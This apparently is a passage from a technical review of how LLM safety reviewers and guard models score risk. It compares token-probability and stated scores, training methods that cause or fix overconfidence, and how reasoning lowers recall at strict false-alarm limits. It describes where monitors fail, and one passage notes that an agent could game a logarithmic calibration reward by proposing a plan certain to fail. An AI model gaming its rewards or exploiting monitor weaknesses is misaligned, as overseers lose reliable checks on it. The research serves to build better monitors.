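Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favour replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, one preferred and one rejected, and added a line to each stating a confidence from 0 to 10. In one test, both replies in a pair had identical text, but one had a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other 0 to 3. The reward model ArmoRM consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the text was a preferred reply or a rejected one. Tülu 2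 DPO, a tuned chat model whose probabilities can serve as rewards, did the same. When the preferred reply had the low number and the rejected reply had the high one, both models favoured the rejected reply much more often than they had without the numbers.

If a reviewer gives a verdict and a confidence in it, this bias pushes the converted risk scores towards 0 and 1. The effect is less clear when the prompt asks for the risk directly. "Risk: 30 out of 100" sounds no more or less confident than "Risk: 80 out of 100", and Leng and colleagues didn't test whether reward models score one higher than the other.

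### Which stage of training is responsible?

Comparisons of base models with their tuned versions can't show that preference fine-tuning is to blame, because the tuned version has usually gone through supervised instruction tuning as well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made such a comparison on MMLU, using the six open-weight models from their experiment on who gave the answer. They ran the tuned versions both with a plain text prompt and in the usual chat format. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was:

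| Score | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Every score was worse after tuning, and most of the change came from tuning rather than the chat format. The stated scores were the worst, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues had found. But the tasks were very different, since three quarters of the answers these models rated were wrong. The table is therefore better evidence of how tuning affects each score than of which score is preferable.

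In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of which kinds of training should preserve calibration. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives its top answer a probability of 70%. Lowering that probability slightly on all of these questions would reduce the model's cross-entropy loss. They prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They also argue, with partial proofs, that ordinary training finds such adjustments if they are easy for the model to learn.

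The adjustments in the proof have the same mathematical form as the shift in log-odds that a reward produces. Cross-entropy training applies such a shift only if it improves the fit to the data, whereas training with a reward applies it whenever it earns more reward, even if the fit gets worse. The theory therefore predicts calibration after cross-entropy training, including supervised fine-tuning, but makes no such prediction for RLHF or for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

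To be calibrated, the model must also be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city but not when it requires a long calculation, so the theory predicts that chain of thought can also break calibration.

To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 replies, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered without chain of thought were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many tuned models were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. On maths problems, base models with chain of thought were underconfident. Their most common answer was often right but made up only a modest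 share of the 50 replies.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B best separates the effects of the training stages. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version with DPO added after fine-tuning, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the preference stage caused the miscalibration, although the evidence comes from only one family of models.

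Leng and colleagues compared the confidence scores that models stated before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, supervised versions of Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B gave a fairly wide range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave high ones. The researchers also ran the preference stage themselves on supervised versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Across six datasets, accuracy generally rose, but the stated scores had a higher ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

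Supervised tuning can sometimes harm calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction tuning and synthetic training data were the main causes of miscalibration. This is compatible with findings that supervised tuning is harmless if the content of the training data matters. Cross-entropy trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples, so if another model wrote those examples and nearly always sounded sure, the trained model's probabilities will be overconfident.

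The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where common human errors are overrepresented. It may also fail on the census questions, since base models' label probabilities were still off by about 0.20 there. Few base models will have been trained on many records of an agent's proposed command and what happened next, so the theory gives little reason to trust a base model's label probabilities on commands.

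### Rewarding an accurate number

Because a badly chosen reward may cause overconfidence, Leng and colleagues tried changing the reward in two ways. First, they trained the reward model to score high confidence higher on preferred replies and low confidence higher on rejected ones. On school maths problems, this lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary PPO.

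The second change leaves the reward model alone. It scores the reply without its confidence statement, compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores, and adjusts it by the stated confidence $c$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(c-0.5)$$

A reply that scores 0.5 below average loses another 0.4 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and gains 0.4 if it states 0.1. Both changes lowered ECE for both models. But the adjustment is linear in $c$, so the highest reward always comes from stating 0 in a below-average reply or 1 in an above-average one, never from stating 0.7 for a 70% chance.

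A squared-error reward does. Suppose the deletion causes harm with probability $h$, the reviewer states a risk of $s$, and the reward is $-(s-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

$$-h(1-s)^2-(1-h)s^2=-(s-h)^2-h(1-h)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $s$, so the reward is highest when $s=h$. If $h$ is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The penalty for overstating is fairly mild here, so an approximate optimum may still be some distance from the true probability.

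Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this idea into a method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $c$, and an automatic check sets $z$ to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is $p^2-(c-p)^2$. This is highest when $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

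The choice of scoring rule matters when the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. Under a logarithmic version of the reward, an answer with a 34% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average if the model reports 34% confidence, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a perverse incentive that the bounded squared error removes.

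Damani and colleagues confirmed it on a toy task that allowed an answer known to be invalid. The model trained with the logarithmic reward gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. Its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was 0.00. The model trained with squared error had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

An agent that rates its own plans could exploit the logarithmic reward, for example by proposing a plan that is certain to fail and correctly predicting the failure. A reviewer that only scores other programs' commands can't do this, because its score doesn't change which command it is scoring.

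*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward as RLCR from a setup close to an operator's choice of threshold. A program uses an answer only if its stated confidence $c$ is at least $t$. A used answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while withholding it earns $2t-1$. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives $2cz-c^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This equals $z-(c-z)^2$, so the squared-error reward is suitable when the training team doesn't know which threshold each user will choose.

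The first method was to state the threshold in the prompt and reward the model accordingly, but the model hardly responded to the threshold. Training Qwen3-4B to state a confidence worked better. After training on maths problems, the model had a calibration error on factual questions similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly.

### Numbers the model hardly ever writes

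A proper scoring rule determines which number would be best, but reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that ECE fell, but the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers did not improve. The model kept choosing among a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

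Their analysis shows why the values persist. If the model writes the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for that number is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all the numbers the model might write. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes "95" 99% of the time and "40" the other 1%. The signal in favour of "40" is about 0.003. It would be about 0.076, 25 times as strong, if the model wrote each number half of the time.

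Wang, Luo and colleagues propose CalibSFT, which adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the replies are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is also 0.4. They then draw equal numbers of replies for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence targets from all the replies but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

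On 16 benchmarks of maths and general reasoning, starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and ranking for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar. The extra stage needs outcomes from many attempts at the same question. These are easy to collect for a maths problem but hard to collect for a deletion that can happen only once, unless the operator can copy the system into a sandbox.

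Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that the problem is having the model write the number. If, for the same case, the model writes 0.9 in half of its runs and 0.5 in the other half, its average squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. A model that avoids this by giving the same number for a case every time tends in practice to reuse the same few numbers across many cases. In their experiments, models trained with RLCR and similar methods still used the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common values.

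The CREDO method reserves two tokens, H and L, for high and low confidence. After the model has written its answer and a short analysis of its confidence, a program renormalizes the probabilities of the two tokens, as it did for the deletion's score of 0.82, and takes the share of H as the confidence $c$. Here, however, training directly adjusts $c$ to reduce the squared error between it and a target based on whether the answer was right. A score like $c$ is called a differentiable readout because it is a smooth function of the model's parameters, which lets the training program compute how each parameter should change. With a written number, the program can only try different numbers and see which get a higher reward.

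Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on maths and programming problems, and its scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. Like CalibSFT, it uses a training target that mixes each reply's result with the success rate on the question. This makes training more stable, but it also pulls the scores towards that success rate, so the optimal score isn't exactly the probability that a particular reply is right. CREDO also needs access to the model's parameters for training and to its token probabilities afterwards, so customers of most hosted models can't use it.

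### Training the verdict token on safety labels

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues directly trained the label probabilities of reviewer-like models. They trained three Qwen3 models, each on 500 texts from the OpenAI Moderation dataset that annotators had labeled "Safe" or "Unsafe". They tested the models on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest, which they had not used in training.

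One version had supervised fine-tuning on the label alone, with no reasoning before it. Another had reinforcement learning, in which the model reasoned first and earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This reward comes from the labels and not from a preference model, but it gives the same incentive to pick the likelier verdict with certainty. A final version added a calibration loss to the reinforcement learning. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

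| Training | Accuracy, Moderation | ECE, Moderation | Accuracy, XSTest | ECE, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 81.8% | 17.3% | 83.6% | 15.5% |
| Supervised | 88.1% | 3.9% | 86.8% | 6.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.8% | 10.7% | 86.2% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with calibration loss | 88.5% | 7.1% | 88.7% | 6.4% |

If nearly all of the ECE is overconfidence, this model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning. Its average confidence on the Moderation texts would have been about 99% before training and 99.5% after it. ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose. The supervised version was trained differently and also gave its verdict without reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

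Yaldiz and colleagues have good evidence that the reasoning matters. When they sampled 64 replies per question from the released models, between 95% and nearly 100% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.99, whether or not they were right. A reward for correct verdicts can't favour moderate probabilities if the model never produces them. When they replaced the reasoning in one case with reasoning from another that led to the opposite verdict, the model switched verdicts at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The probability of the verdict token apparently measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to a verdict rather than how likely that verdict was to be right.

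Their calibration loss applies only to the verdict token. It pushes the probability of a correct verdict towards 1, but when the verdict is wrong, it pushes the probability of each of the two labels towards 0.5. They chose 0.5 instead of 0 so that the written verdict would still agree with the reasoning before it.

This choice has a cost. If a verdict is right with probability $h$, its average target is

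$$h\cdot 1+(1-h)\cdot 0.5=\frac{1+h}{2}$$

A verdict that is right 70% of the time would get a probability of 0.85 even after perfect training. At an accuracy of 88.5%, the average confidence would be about 94%. That is nearly six points too high, a gap close to the measured ECE of 7.1%. An operator could correct for this by doubling the confidence and subtracting 1, but the correction would be accurate only if training came close to the optimum.

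Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same 500 labels did at least as well here for a team that mainly wants a calibrated label probability. It had the lowest ECE on the Moderation texts at all three model sizes, although it was less accurate than reinforcement learning for the two smaller models. All of these versions learned to predict annotators' labels. To get a score calibrated to how often commands actually lose records, the team would need a few hundred commands with known consequences, including some that a cautious reviewer would have blocked.

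## Which score catches more harm when false alarms must be rare?

When false alarms must be rare, the token-probability score catches more harm than the verbalized score if the model gives its verdict without reasoning first. Most of that lead disappears if the model reasons in writing before the verdict. Chegini and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made the main direct comparison by testing both scores on benchmark texts labeled safe or unsafe.

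### Two scores from one prompt

Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to classify each text and state its confidence in that classification from 0 to 100. Each reply therefore gave both a token-probability score and a verbalized score. To switch reasoning off, they closed the model's reasoning section before the model had written anything in it.

The table gives recall at 1% false positives. Four of the datasets contain users' prompts and five contain assistants' responses.

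| Dataset | Texts | Token, no reasoning | Stated, no reasoning | Token, reasoning | Stated, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | prompts | 39.7% | 4.7% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | prompts | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 29.0% |
| ToxicChat | prompts | 46.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| WildGuard | prompts | 54.1% | 35.4% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| WildGuard | responses | 21.1% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
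| BeaverTails | responses | 20.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | responses | 10.6% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| SafeRLHF | responses | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| XSTest | responses | 94.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 42.3% |
| Average, weighted by size | | 30.6% | 10.0% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the token-probability score caught more harm than the stated score on all nine datasets. With reasoning, the two scores were nearly equal on average, and the stated score caught more on three datasets, all of users' prompts. The token-probability score without reasoning caught the most of the four options on every dataset except OpenAI Moderation. The stated score did worst on responses, where it caught nothing in any of the five datasets unless the model reasoned first.

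This evidence comes from a single model and concerns only recall. Chegini and colleagues did not measure the calibration of the two scores, so the result doesn't conflict with findings that stated numbers are often closer to observed frequencies. Some datasets are also small. All the XSTest figures are multiples of 1/78, which suggests that XSTest had only 78 harmful responses.

The prompt may have put the stated score at a disadvantage. One of its sample replies pairs the verdict "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15 (35 in the version for responses), which is contradictory because, with only two verdicts, confidence that low implies the other verdict is more likely. The prompt also asked for confidence in a verdict instead of the risk itself, and models rarely use the lower part of a confidence scale.

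The prompt's wording also affected the token-probability score. With a plain prompt that asked only for a classification, QwQ-32B's average recall was 31.7% without reasoning, about the same as before, but only 8.1% with reasoning. A company that let the model reason would therefore have caught more harm by asking it for a number (15.5% recall) than by using the label probabilities from the plain prompt.

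### How ties produce zero recall

Despite a recall of zero, the stated numbers mostly ranked the texts in the same order as the token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scores give the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it, and the lowest value on any dataset was 0.68.

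The two findings are compatible because stated scores take few values, and no threshold can separate tied cases. Suppose a reviewer scores the risk of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful actions as either 95 or 5 out of 100. Eighty of the harmful actions and 15 of the harmless ones get a 95, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. But if at most 1% of harmless actions may be flagged, only 10 false alarms are allowed, and flagging the actions scored 95 would raise 15. The reviewer therefore can't flag anything, and recall is zero. If the limit were 1.5%, recall would be 80%.

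Token probabilities would give these 95 actions different scores. If 70 of the harmful ones and nine of the harmless ones scored above 0.97, a threshold there would catch 70% of the harmful actions within the limit. The Spearman correlation could still be high, because it depends on the order of all 1,100 actions, while recall at 1% depends on the order of the few with the highest scores.

The zero also depends on the rule that actions with the same score get the same treatment. A program that flagged a random two thirds of the actions scored 95 would raise ten false alarms on average and catch about 53 harmful actions, but few companies would want to block deletions at random. Breaking the ties with a second signal that ranks these actions better than chance would catch more. The token-probability score is an obvious candidate, though Chegini and colleagues did not test it as a tie-breaker.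 Averaging over the possible rating digits, instead of using the digit the model wrote, also breaks ties.

### What reasoning costs the token-probability score

Chegini and colleagues also compared token-probability scores with and without reasoning in several other models, using plain prompts on the same nine datasets. One of these models was a version of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned as a guard, using examples that included written reasoning.

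| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, no reasoning | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, tuned as a guard | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
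| Llama 3 8B, not tuned as a guard | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |

Reasoning changed accuracy by less than four percentage points in either direction but lowered recall at 1% false positives for every model. For the tuned guard, recall fell by about two thirds even though accuracy rose. The gap narrows when more false positives are allowed. At 5%, the guard caught 62.6% of harmful texts without reasoning and 46.0% with it.

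Guard training also widened the gap between Llama 3 8B's recall with and without reasoning. Recall without reasoning rose from 31.8% to 40.0%, while recall with reasoning fell from 29.5% to 13.8%.

After reasoning, most of the tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, many more were between 0.3 and 0.7. Recall falls after reasoning because some harmless texts get some of the highest risk scores. Pushing all the scores towards 0 or 1 without changing their order wouldn't affect recall at a given false-alarm rate.

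Token-probability scores can also fall to zero recall, and XSTest is an extreme case. With a threshold of 0.5, the tuned guard with reasoning caught 97.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 17.9% of the harmless ones. When false alarms had to stay within 1%, it caught none of the harmful responses, and at 5% it caught only 2.6%, because nearly all of them scored no higher than a small group of harmless ones.

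Reasoning can help where it produces few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could detect answers that went beyond a source text. On one dataset of questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. With a threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the good answers in that dataset, compared with 17.3% of the harmless texts in the safety datasets. But averaged over all six datasets of this type, QwQ-32B's recall was higher without reasoning (51.8%) than with it (39.2%).

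### How the verdict becomes certain

To see when the scores became extreme, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after every token, added the beginning of the verdict line and read the label probabilities. For one harmless prompt from ToxicChat, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average probability over many false alarms also rose steadily, in several models and in both tasks.

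Some of this rise comes from averaging only over harmless texts that the model ended up calling unsafe, since their final probabilities had to be above 0.5. In another of the paper's results, Llama 3 8B flagged 1,095 harmless texts as unsafe without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, which left 453 false alarms. Reasoning removed more than half of the false alarms but made the model nearly certain about many of those that remained. This helps a company that blocks above 0.5, but not one that needs the threshold to separate the remaining false alarms from real harm.

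The label probabilities become extreme because the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model writes the label. If the reviewer of the deletion has just written "no backup check, so this is dangerous", then "unsafe" is almost certain to follow. The swapping experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues supports this explanation, because substituting reasoning from a case with the opposite verdict nearly always reversed the label.

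Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, ran into the same problem in fact-checking. A judge model read a claim with evidence and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The model sometimes chose supported or refuted when the benchmark's label was "conflicting", and Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been a close second. The model was required to write a short explanation before its verdict.

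The probabilities were useless for this purpose. Across 279 replies from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, the written verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. If those probabilities were calibrated, the model would make at most one error in 50,000 verdicts, but it wrongly picked a side in 57 cases. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens in any of those cases. Xu had also tried asking for a single letter, but the main alternatives to the chosen letter were then punctuation marks and text fragments, and the other three verdicts had probabilities below one in ten billion.

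A model that gives no alternative may still have noticed the conflict. In new conversations, Xu asked models whether the evidence pointed both ways, without mentioning a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. It's unclear whether gpt-oss-120b noticed the conflict, because it did not pass Xu's check that it answered such questions reliably.

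Xu's task was fact-checking, but many safety reviewers also put an explanation before the verdict. A company that plans to use the label probabilities can put the verdict first instead.

### Does the reasoning decide anything?

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, studied a guard trained to reason before its verdict and concludes that the verdict is effectively fixed before the guard writes its reasoning. When Na generated the reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, only about 5% of verdicts changed. One might expect more changes if the verdict followed from the reasoning. Na also fitted a linear probe to the guard's hidden state at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both early on and at the end.

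This result is consistent with the swapping experiment if the text determines which way the reasoning leans and the reasoning then determines the label. New reasoning for the same text usually leans the same way, while reasoning taken from another case doesn't depend on the text.

The model tends to make the same mistake each time, so repeated runs with reasoning will not remove most false alarms. But even rare changes in the verdict between runs matter when the false-alarm limit is 1%. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a later study of a guard for text and images, two runs disagreed on 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. Suppose that 5% of harmless actions are borderline, and that half of the possible explanations for each of them end in a near-certain "unsafe". Two runs would then disagree on only 2.5% of harmless actions, but each run would also give 2.5%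 of harmless actions a score close to 1, more than twice the limit.

### Guards with and without reasoning

The later study also found the most extreme polarization in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which writes about 238 tokens before each verdict. Na reports that 99.8% of its verdict-token scores were at zero or one, and that the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at 1% false positives. Rounding may have contributed. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, and doesn't say whether the final probabilities used a finer format. Anyone who reads token probabilities can avoid ties from rounding by calculating the log-odds at higher precision.

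Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, writes nothing. Its score doesn't come from label tokens, so it is neither a token-probability score nor a verbalized one. The guard turns the request, the response and any image into one list of numbers $h$. A small trained component, called a head, compares $h$ with reference vectors $r_k$ that it has learned, two for safe cases and four for harmful ones:

$$z_c=\log\left(\frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K_c}e^{\cos(h,\,r_k^c)/0.2}\right),\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{harm}}-z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

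Here $c$ is "safe" or "harm" and $K_c$ is the number of reference vectors for that class. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so each $z$ lies between −5 and 5, and the score lies between 0.00005 and 0.99995.

ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after Na adjusted its temperature. It took 0.07 seconds per verdict, compared with about 10 seconds for the reasoning guard, and had a slightly higher F1 for harmful responses. But Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. When ResponseGuard checked responses sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, so a company with a strict limit on false alarms would need a much higher threshold.

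In Na's earlier study, LeanGuard, a text classifier with 395 million parameters, caught 44.8% of harmful texts at a 1% false positive rate, while a reasoning guard scored by its verdict token caught 10.1%. Na points out that rescaling the reasoning guard's scores can't close this gap.

However, the two guards also differ in ways other than reasoning, as LeanGuard has a different architecture, newer pretraining and a score that comes from a trained head. Na ran a fairer comparison by training the same Llama model with and without reasoning. The F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.4%, but this comparison did not cover recall at 1%. The tuned Llama guard of Chegini and colleagues, with 40.0% and 13.8%, is therefore better evidence that reasoning itself lowers recall.

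### Differences between model families

Some reasoning models polarize much less than others. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested base, tuned and reasoning models on multiple-choice questions in general knowledge, science and maths. It compared the probability of the answer letter after any reasoning with whether the answer was correct.

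The results for reasoning models differed by developer. With OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the reasoning settled on one answer early, and nearly all of the probability was on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models went through several answers in their reasoning, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. They were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suggest that training methods explain the difference, but they could not test this because the developers don't publish enough detail about them.

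These differences may not carry over to safety verdicts. The Qwen3 models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested on safety labels were nearly always close to certain after reasoning. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which Müller and colleagues also used, lost nearly half of its recall, and QwQ-32B lost about three quarters. A model may compare the answers when a question has four plausible ones, but argue for a single verdict when asked about safety. Neither study tested this explanation.

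Müller and colleagues also distinguish polarization from overconfidence. Temperature scaling can correct scores that are merely too high, but if nearly all the scores are the same, no correction can recover the order of the cases. An operator can check for this by plotting the scores of harmful and harmless cases before choosing a threshold.

Stated confidence was an unreliable substitute in their tests. It clustered at a few high values, and in instruction-tuned models it did not correlate with correctness. It did somewhat better in reasoning models, especially in gpt-oss on the hardest questions, so stated confidence may be the more useful score for gpt-oss after reasoning.

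### Averaging the scores with and without reasoning

A company that wants the accuracy of reasoning without losing so much recall can run the model with and without reasoning and average the two token-probability scores. Chegini and colleagues tried this with equal weights. On the Covid-19 questions, QwQ-32B's recall was 79.2% with the averaged score, 70.6% with reasoning alone, and 26.6% without reasoning.

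The method works well because of the polarization. If $s_0$ is the score without reasoning and the score with reasoning is almost exactly 0 or 1, the average is

$$\bar s\approx\begin{cases}\tfrac12+\tfrac12 s_0 & \text{if the reasoning ends in "unsafe"}\\[2pt] \tfrac12 s_0 & \text{if it ends in "safe"}\end{cases}$$

Every action judged unsafe after reasoning ranks above every action judged safe, and $s_0$ determines the order within each group. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as reasoning. A stricter threshold flags an action only if the reasoning ends in "unsafe" and the score without reasoning is also high. If the deletion scores 0.82 without reasoning and 0.98 with it, the average is 0.90.

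The results on the nine safety datasets fit this description, although these models were less polarized than the formula assumes:

| Model | Recall at 1%, no reasoning | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, average | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 80.0% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
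| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 80.5% | 81.8% | 82.2% |

On safety texts, averaging barely improved recall over what the models achieved without reasoning, and it lowered recall for two of the five models. This is likely because a harmful text that the model judges safe after reasoning can average at most about 0.5, however high its other score is. Averaging still improved accuracy with little loss of recall. A company that cares only about recall under a strict limit on false alarms could skip the reasoning and save most of the cost.

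Chegini and colleagues also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure. With reasoning, requiring 90% certainty raised recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction made less difference without reasoning, but recall was still better overall when the models didn't reason.

Averaging and switching off reasoning both require access to token probabilities and control over reasoning. Where a model offers neither, as with GPT-6 Astra, users can still count verdicts over several runs. Müller and colleagues found that the share of agreeing answers among ten runs was well calibrated on science and maths questions. But ten runs can give only eleven different scores, so ties could again leave no usable threshold below 1% false positives.

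## Which score is more consistent?

If the reviewer scores the same deletion twice without reasoning first, its two token-probability scores will be almost identical, but its stated scores can differ widely unless the program always takes the most probable number. Either score can change when the prompt does, and in tests on question answering, changing the prompt often reversed which score looked better. A stated score can also contradict the model's verdict. This is much less likely with a token-probability score, because it comes from the same probabilities as the verdict.

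### Running the same input twice

A token-probability score comes from one run of the model's computation over the prompt (a forward pass), which has no randomness by design. To get a stated score, the program also has to pick tokens, and at a temperature of 1 it draws them at random according to their probabilities. Suppose the model is rating the deletion's risk and gives "30" a probability of 0.4, and "20" and "60" a probability of 0.3 each. Two stated scores will then match only 34% of the time, and 30% of stated scores will be above 50.

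Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would give 30 every time. This makes the stated score repeatable but doesn't reduce the model's uncertainty. "60" still has a probability of 0.3, but the operator no longer sees it. A second reviewer that gives "30" a probability of 0.99 would look just as consistent.

Even greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) does not always give the same text. Computers round as they add, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software for graphics processors (GPUs), this order depends partly on which requests are processed together. The same prompt can therefore produce different text alone and in a batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the text can also vary with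 the type and number of GPUs. In one of its examples, rounding swapped the two most probable tokens. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation.

Rounding affects the two scores differently. If it changes the gap between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe" by a small amount $\Delta d$, the token-probability score $s$ changes by about

$$\Delta s\approx s(1-s)\,\Delta d$$

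A change of 0.1 in the gap would move a score of 0.82 by about 0.015 and a score of 0.99 by 0.001. A stated score from greedy decoding usually wouldn't change. But if "30" and "60" had probabilities of 0.351 and 0.349, a tiny rounding error could double the stated risk.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary in practice. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on the same questions, alongside other requests, and tracked the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Most of the probabilities were close to zero, where the formula predicts little variation, so the 90% figure overstates how stable larger probabilities are. Those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more. The variation grew with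 the number of requests in a batch, but hardly depended on the model or the hardware.

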